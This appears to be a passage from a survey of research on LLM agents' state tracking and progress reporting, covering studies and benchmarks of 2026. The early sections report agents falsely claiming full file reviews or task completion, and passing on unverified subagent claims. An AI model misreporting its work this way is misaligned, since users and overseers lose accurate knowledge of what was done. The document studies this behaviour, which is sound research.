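Even a single run can be hard to classify. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix a slow phone connection. The agent declared the task done, although the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps and the benchmark required at least 200. The measurement was in the record, so the agent had the information it needed. It may have overlooked the number or thought that 27.5 was good enough.

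### Reviews of files that nobody opened

Comparing an agent's report with its own record can reveal reporting errors that have nothing to do with the state of the world. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues did this for file reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They gave agents five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files together fitted into every model's context.

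The transcript shows which files an agent read. Smyth and colleagues used a lenient test, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. Agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. The table gives percentages of all runs for four of the twelve models and for all twelve together.

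| | Read something from every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| All twelve models | 32 | 13 | 19 | 36 |

These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers designed the tasks to require long, tedious reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour.

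Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. It is more likely that the models wrote a typical closing statement for a review without consulting the record than that they lost track of what they had read. An agent can lose count when it compares the list of files with everything it has opened, but this kind of error should lead it to overclaim mostly when only a few files are missing.

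This doesn't show that the models knew their claims were false. The researchers chose not to question the agents afterwards, to keep the tasks natural. Asking an agent which files it had not opened would help to separate the two explanations. A correct answer would mean that the model could recover the information but had left it out of its report.

Some false claims may also come from a wrong record. Several of the agents could hand parts of the review to subagents, which are copies of a model that work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if any subagent had read it. But the main agent receives only what a subagent sends back, so it may repeat a false claim without any sign that the claim is false. According to the study, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

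In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to read every file, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they didn't disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. For the three GPT models, the rate was close to 100% even without delegation, so subagents can't be the main cause for those models.

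The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more (77%), but their users had a warning.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work. If the people or programs that grade a model see only a convincing summary, an honest admission of a gap can score lower than a false claim. They didn't test this, but they note that OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and tried to reduce them by rewarding honest admissions on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

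### Reports halfway through a task

Wang and colleagues looked at reports during a task as well as at the end. They required agents in τ²-bench to end every message to the customer with one of four tags to show whether the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or was done. To find the correct tag for each message, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state.

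Two models that did not reason before answering, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, gave correct tags at least 90% of the time before they acted and 87% to 89% of the time after completing the task. In between, they were right only 6% to 12% of the time. In the models whose accuracy was lowest at this stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already left. These agents appear to have failed to register their own changes.

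Other details make this less likely. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed the task although both of its midway tags were "ready to act". Runs in which every midway tag was wrong were also concentrated in tasks with several faults to fix. An agent that has repaired one fault and is about to repair the next is, in a sense, ready to act. The model may have used the tag to describe its next step, while the researchers used it to describe the whole task.

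Scores can also depend heavily on format. GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra put their tags inside a structured wrapper that the researchers' scoring program did not accept. The table shows the percentage of correct tags before and after Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper.

| | Before acting | Midway | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with wrapper | 65.3 | 28.6 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without wrapper | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
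| GPT-6 Astra, with wrapper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without wrapper | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

Without the wrapper, GPT-6 Astra never gave a wrong tag midway through a task, but it used the "done" tag in only about half of the cases where the task was complete. All of its wrong tags in those cases named an earlier stage. These errors were more common when the customer had not yet confirmed that the problem was solved, and their rate also differed in tasks that ended with a transfer to a human. The model may have been waiting for confirmation before using the "done" tag, which would be sensible.

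A second experiment by Wang and colleagues gives the best evidence that poor reports can have causes other than poor tracking. They scripted the whole conversation and asked for a report at fixed points. Most models again did much worse while work was under way than at the end. The researchers then stated the true stage in the prompt, so the models no longer had to work it out. In the six models with a clear gap between mid-task and final performance, this could have closed at most a sixth of the gap. The models mostly failed by leaving out the report or calling the next tool instead, and much less often by naming the wrong stage.

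Reports could also change when progress on the task did not. When the researchers removed a tool that the agent still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6% to 64%. Some models may have used the tag to report that their own part was done, which again would be a different reading of the tag rather than a mistake about the world.

### When a report becomes part of the record

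Agents sometimes have to rely on reports that other agents wrote, or that they wrote themselves in an earlier run. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model controls a simulated household robot. The software doesn't update a central description of the rooms when the robot grabs or places an object, so the model has to keep track of these changes itself. At the end of a task, the model writes a report with its own assessment of whether it succeeded and a description of what it did. The software saves the report, and the model can search for it when it later gets a similar task.

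Shaji and colleagues found that the model sometimes reported success when the task had failed. If the model retrieves such a report in a later run, it is in much the same position as the models that received a false success receipt in AppWorld. It can read its record correctly and still plan as if the task had succeeded.

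## What improves when the state is written down or checked

If an agent fails because it has lost track of the world, telling it how things stand should help. Suppose two copies of an agent have the same record, and one of them also gets a true description of the current state. The benefit is

gain = P(success | record, state) − P(success | record)

A positive gain suggests that the agent wasn't getting the state from its record, or wasn't using it. This assumes that the description is true, doesn't also suggest what to do, and is the only difference between the two runs. The main objection is that these assumptions often fail. Extra text can give the model more computation, and a description limited to the relevant facts gives the agent a hint about what is relevant. For example, the truthful notes in AgentCE-Bench helped mostly because they gave the right entry.

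Even when an agent clearly does better because the state was written down, we can't tell whether the state was missing from the model's activations or present but unused, because writing it down could help in both cases.

### Supplying the true state

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) ran this test in three simple games. In ListWorld, the agent removes unwanted items from a list by giving their positions, and each removal shifts the items after it. For example, to remove B and D from the list A, B, C, D, the agent first removes the item at position 1 (counting from 0), which moves D from position 3 to position 2. In TreeWorld, the agent searches a branching structure one node at a time, and in GridWorld it walks to a goal while avoiding holes.

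At each step, the software could add the current state, a hint about the next step of an optimal plan, or both. It worked out the state from the task and the agent's own history, so the agent could have inferred the same state on its own. When the software supplied the state, it could also delete the older history.

The experiments mainly used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Supplying the state helped most in TreeWorld, where the agent has to remember which branches it hasn't explored, and made little difference in GridWorld. Planning hints did help in GridWorld, so the state descriptions weren't simply serving as planning hints. In ListWorld, deleting the old history helped most, perhaps because the model could no longer confuse outdated positions with current ones.

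Larger models gained more from the written state when the researchers gave them longer tasks to equalise the starting success rates. Deleting the history helped the two smaller models but hurt the two larger ones. The experiments didn't test irrelevant text of the same length, so they don't fully answer the objection about extra text.

*Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation* (2026) reports a weaker version of the test. When ten models were given the true state of a consultation along with the dialogue so far, all ten wrote replies closer to the reference replies. The average gain was 10.75 points on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording. But the state of a consultation may reveal what kind of reply should come next, and similar wording doesn't mean better advice.

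*SCOPER* (2026), a benchmark for agents that move around and handle objects in a simulator, includes a more precise test. In one condition, the agent is told after each action only whether the action had its intended effect. If agents did better in this condition, that would suggest they have trouble recognising the results of their actions rather than trouble planning.

### Keeping the state outside the model

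Outside such experiments, nobody can hand the agent the true state, so the software has to estimate it. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, built a separate store that the agent can question in ordinary language. It holds known facts, such as what the agent is carrying, and a probability for each place where an unseen object might be. If the agent finds the object, its location gets a probability of one. If the agent searches place x without finding it, the store updates the probability b of each place r as follows:

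b′(r) = 0, if r = x

b′(r) = b(r) / (1 − b(x)), otherwise

If an object is equally likely to be in any of four places, and an agent searches one of them, the fridge, without finding it, the probability for each of the other three rises from 25% to 33%. This standard belief update assumes that searching moves nothing and always finds the object if it is there.

Kumar and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, a grid game with a limited field of view. Combining the store with a checker that rejects invalid actions improved every agent. Sonnet was already close to the maximum in the first two games, where it mainly became a little faster, but it improved substantially in BabyAI.

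The control most relevant to tracking is a version of the store that records what the agent has observed but has no probabilities for unseen objects. This version helped the Llama and Qwen agents in some settings, but the full store consistently did better. The difference comes partly from knowledge outside the agent's record, because the researchers gave the full store a list of the places where each game can initially put an object. In one ALFWorld task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. Without the store, it used up its steps searching other places, including some where the game never puts eggs. It lacked a fact about the game and hadn't necessarily forgotten anything it had done.

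Another test removed the probabilities but kept the list of possible places. In a version of ALFWorld where some places were much more likely than others, agents without the probabilities eventually did about as well but took longer, so the probabilities helped them search in a better order.

The store does not change the model's weights or how it processes text. Rules that the researchers wrote for each game update the store, and the model still has to choose the right query and act on the answer. The results show that an accurate external state is useful, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could maintain one itself.

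### A description made just before each change

Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, have the state assembled only when the agent is about to change something. The procedure has four steps:

1. The main agent proposes an action that would alter the environment.
2. A second agent, running on a language model, looks through the record for relevant facts and can make read-only calls to find missing ones.
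3. It approves the action or rejects it.
4. After a rejection, the main agent sees the conflicting evidence and proposes a new action.

On ALFWorld, ACCORD raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points for both models tested, from 70.6% to 78.0% for GPT-5-mini and from 80.7% to 88.1% for Qwen3.5-27B. Each model completed eight more of the 109 tasks. The table shows the percentage of AppWorld tasks completed.

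| | Normal tasks, baseline | Normal tasks, ACCORD | Harder tasks, baseline | Harder tasks, ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 | 92.3 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 | 81.5 | 63.1 | 69.8 |

Neither extra computation nor extra information gathered at the start explains these gains by itself. When GPT-5-mini reconsidered each proposed change without new evidence, its success rate fell to 60.1% on the normal AppWorld tasks and 62.4% on ALFWorld. A prompt to explore the environment before starting the task lowered the normal AppWorld score slightly, to 61.9%.

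A prompt to inspect actual content instead of guessing did help. Together, the two prompts raised GPT-5-mini's score to 72.0% on the normal tasks and 60.4% on the harder ones. They therefore account for 8.3 points of ACCORD's 14.3-point gain on the normal tasks and 18.4 points of its 20.6-point gain on the harder ones. The second agent added the rest, so most of the improvement came from telling the main agent to inspect the content.

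Jiang and colleagues also examined 30 failed GPT-5-mini runs from each benchmark. On ALFWorld, the necessary information was already in the record in 20 runs and missing in 8. On AppWorld, it was present in 10 and missing in 11. A string-matching script labelled the ALFWorld failures and a language model labelled the AppWorld ones, so these counts are rough estimates, but they suggest that many of the failures would have happened even with a longer record.

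Much of the missing information was also unrelated to the agent's own changes. In one example, a user asks the agent to order everything on a checklist, but the shopping cart already contains other items. An agent that orders the whole cart has failed to check what was already there, even if it tracked its own actions perfectly. ACCORD's gains therefore don't measure how often agents lose track of the effects of their own actions.

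ACCORD also leaves the main model unchanged. It places relevant facts near the decision, which may help a model that would otherwise have to retrieve them from far back in the record.

### Checking the world

Looking again can correct a wrong belief, but it takes time the agent could have spent on the task. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, studied this trade-off with GPT-4o mini in three simulated environments. The agent kept a list of beliefs, such as which tools were available and which doors were open. Checking one entry replaced it with the true value but used a step.

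They compared seven policies. Some agents never checked, checked at random, checked at regular intervals, or checked whatever they reported being least sure of. Two versions of the researchers' own method, EnvProbe, ranked the entries by

priority = importance + relevance to the next action + time since the last check + reported uncertainty

One version checked the top entry if its priority passed a threshold, and the other also used a language model. The seventh policy was given information that no real agent could have, namely which entries were wrong.

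In the tool environment, where the agent's own actions can change what it has to track, the threshold version ended with 43.1% of its entries correct, compared with 31.3% for regular checks. In the two spatial environments, where things can also change by themselves, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

It is less clear that checking is better than not checking. An agent that never checked scored 38.7% in the spatial environments, more than EnvProbe. The paper's comparisons give the uncertainty policy two different spatial scores, 35.2% and 30.3%, so the comparisons may not all cover the same runs. The tables don't include an agent that never checked in the tool environment.

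It is also unclear how EnvProbe achieved its largest improvement. In the spatial environments, 73.5% of its checks corrected a wrong entry, compared with 55.0% of random checks. In the tool environment, none of its checks counted as useful by the same measure, which Song and Cai attribute to a limitation of the scoring.

More accurate beliefs didn't always mean more completed tasks. When Song and Cai removed reported uncertainty from the priority score, accuracy in the tool environment rose to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. They derive a limit that helps to explain this. Suppose an agent has H steps, spends C of them on checks, and needs K useful actions to finish. If each action has at most a probability η of being useful, then

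P(success) ≤ min(1, η(H − C) / K)

Suppose an agent has 40 steps, needs 20 useful actions to succeed, and has η = 0.6. Its success rate can be at most 90% if it spends ten steps on checks, and at most 60% if it spends twenty. But if the twenty checks raise η to 0.9, the limit returns to 90%. Checking therefore helps when it improves the remaining actions enough to make up for the steps it uses.

Many real agents have more room to check the state, because reading a file takes little work compared with repairing a bad edit. With ACCORD, the share of GPT-5-mini's calls that only read data rose from 70.4% to 82.7% on the normal AppWorld tasks, and its success rate also rose. The ALFWorld script that repeated failed actions also needed few extra steps.

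Several systems store the task state externally and check it. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), one agent maintains the task state, another carries out the next part of the task with a fresh context, and a third inspects the result with read-only access. Only facts verified in the environment enter the stored state. With Qwen 3.7-Plus, success rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *StructAgent* (2026) also requires verification before it records progress, and raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 31.6% to 62.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. In *Beyond Memory* (2026), the software checks whether the stored state is consistent and whether the agent keeps acting without making progress.

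These gains are large, but each system changes several things at once. A fresh context or a better division of the task could help even if the stored state did not.

A check changes only what the model reads, so a model that hardly reacts to the results of its actions, like the small ALFWorld agents, may react just as little to the result of a check.

### Training on states and transitions

Training can change the model itself. Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, tried an early form of this, which they call situation supervision. They trained BART to predict the next piece of text T′ from the text so far T, and also to predict a description S of the situation. Training maximised

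Σ log p(T′ | T) + Σ log p(S | T)

where the second sum covers only the examples with a description. Both predictions use the same encoder, so its activations have to carry information about the situation. After training, the model produces the next text directly, without writing the description first.

When BART was trained on 1,000 examples from TextWorld, 79.4% of its proposed actions made sense in the game. Adding state descriptions to half of the examples and having the model infer the rest raised this to 83.4%, about the same as training on 10,000 examples without descriptions (83.6%). State descriptions also raised accuracy from 36.5% to 43.6% on a task where the model had to spot physically impossible events in short stories.

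Describing everything in the game gave 78.0%, no better than giving no description. Describing only facts that were already known and relevant to possible next actions gave 81.5%. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but they fit the finding that readers mostly track what may have consequences.

Li and colleagues also had GPT-3 write a description of the situation before continuing. To control for prompt length, they compared prompts whose examples included descriptions with prompts of the same total length that contained more examples but no descriptions. The prompts with descriptions did better on both tasks, by 65.0% to 56.7% in TextWorld and 70.7% to 60.5% on the stories. This rules out prompt length, but unlike the BART result, the gain could still come from the extra computation GPT-3 gets by writing the description, as models do whenever they reason in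 writing.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, applied a similar idea to agents. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks and training makes its more successful actions more likely. Lu and colleagues also trained the same model to predict the observation after each of a selection of its actions:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + λ · prediction loss

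The weight λ is large when the agent is doing badly and shrinks as its rewards improve. The standard prediction loss, −log p, made the agents worse than reinforcement learning alone. It puts heavy pressure on words that nobody could predict, such as random product names. The researchers instead used 1 − p, which reduces this pressure by a factor of 100 for a word with a probability of 1%. They also stopped training on words once the model gave them a probability above 20%.

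In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead trained agents to bring about particular states. A program explores the environment at random and saves observations that it can reproduce. The agent starts from the same initial state and earns a reward if it reaches the saved observation. It then trains on ordinary tasks.

The table compares the success rates (in percent) of both methods with those of reinforcement learning alone. The other benchmark is WebShop for the prediction method and ScienceWorld for State2State.

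| | ALFWorld, RL alone | ALFWorld, with method | Other benchmark, RL alone | Other benchmark, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.0 | 77.9 | 60.6 | 68.6 |
| Prediction, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 80.6 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| State2State, Qwen3-4B | 86.1 | 92.0 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| State2State, Qwen3-8B | 92.4 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

The prediction study has the better control. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the observations so they no longer matched the actions, the smaller model scored 72.2% on ALFWorld and 61.2% on WebShop. With random words instead, it scored 69.8% and 60.8%. So most of the gain depended on learning which action led to which result, and extra training on similar text contributed little.

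In the main State2State comparison, the agents with the extra stage also got more training. Lei and colleagues address this in a smaller experiment. Agents that did State2State training in ScienceWorld before training in ALFWorld reached 89.4% success in ALFWorld, compared with 86.9% for agents that first trained for the same number of steps on ordinary ScienceWorld tasks and 86.1% for agents with no first stage. State2State was less reliable without later training on ordinary tasks, and the 4-billion-parameter model's ScienceWorld score fell from 23.6% to 21.0%.

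Both methods change the model's weights, but the trained model still depends on its record during a run. Higher success rates don't show whether it now updates the state as it goes or has become better at reconstructing it. Intervening on the activations could help distinguish the two, as erasing the removal tag did in the boxes task.

### A stored value that goes stale

Suppose an agent changes a timeout in `config/settings.yaml` from 30 to 60 seconds, and its external store records the new value. The agent then runs a setup script to install a missing package. The script also copies a default settings file over the edited one, which resets the timeout to 30, but prints only "Setup complete". The agent is about to start a job that needs the longer timeout.

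A store that relies on the agent's commands and their output still lists the timeout as 60, and searching the record for relevant facts returns the same number. The agent would find the mistake if it read the file again, but it needs a reason to do so. If it checks only what it is unsure of, it will probably skip the timeout, because it set the value itself. EnvProbe's priority score, which gives more weight to entries that matter for the next action, could prompt the agent to read the file. So could ACCORD's second agent, which examines the proposed job before it starts. The inspector in LongHorizon-Harness would catch the reset only if it checked the settings after a step that was meant to install a package.

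Training might teach a model that setup scripts often overwrite settings. But predicting the script's output wouldn't teach it this directly, because the script prints "Setup complete" whether or not it changed the timeout. The model could learn about the side effect only from runs in which a later step read the settings file or failed because of the changed timeout.
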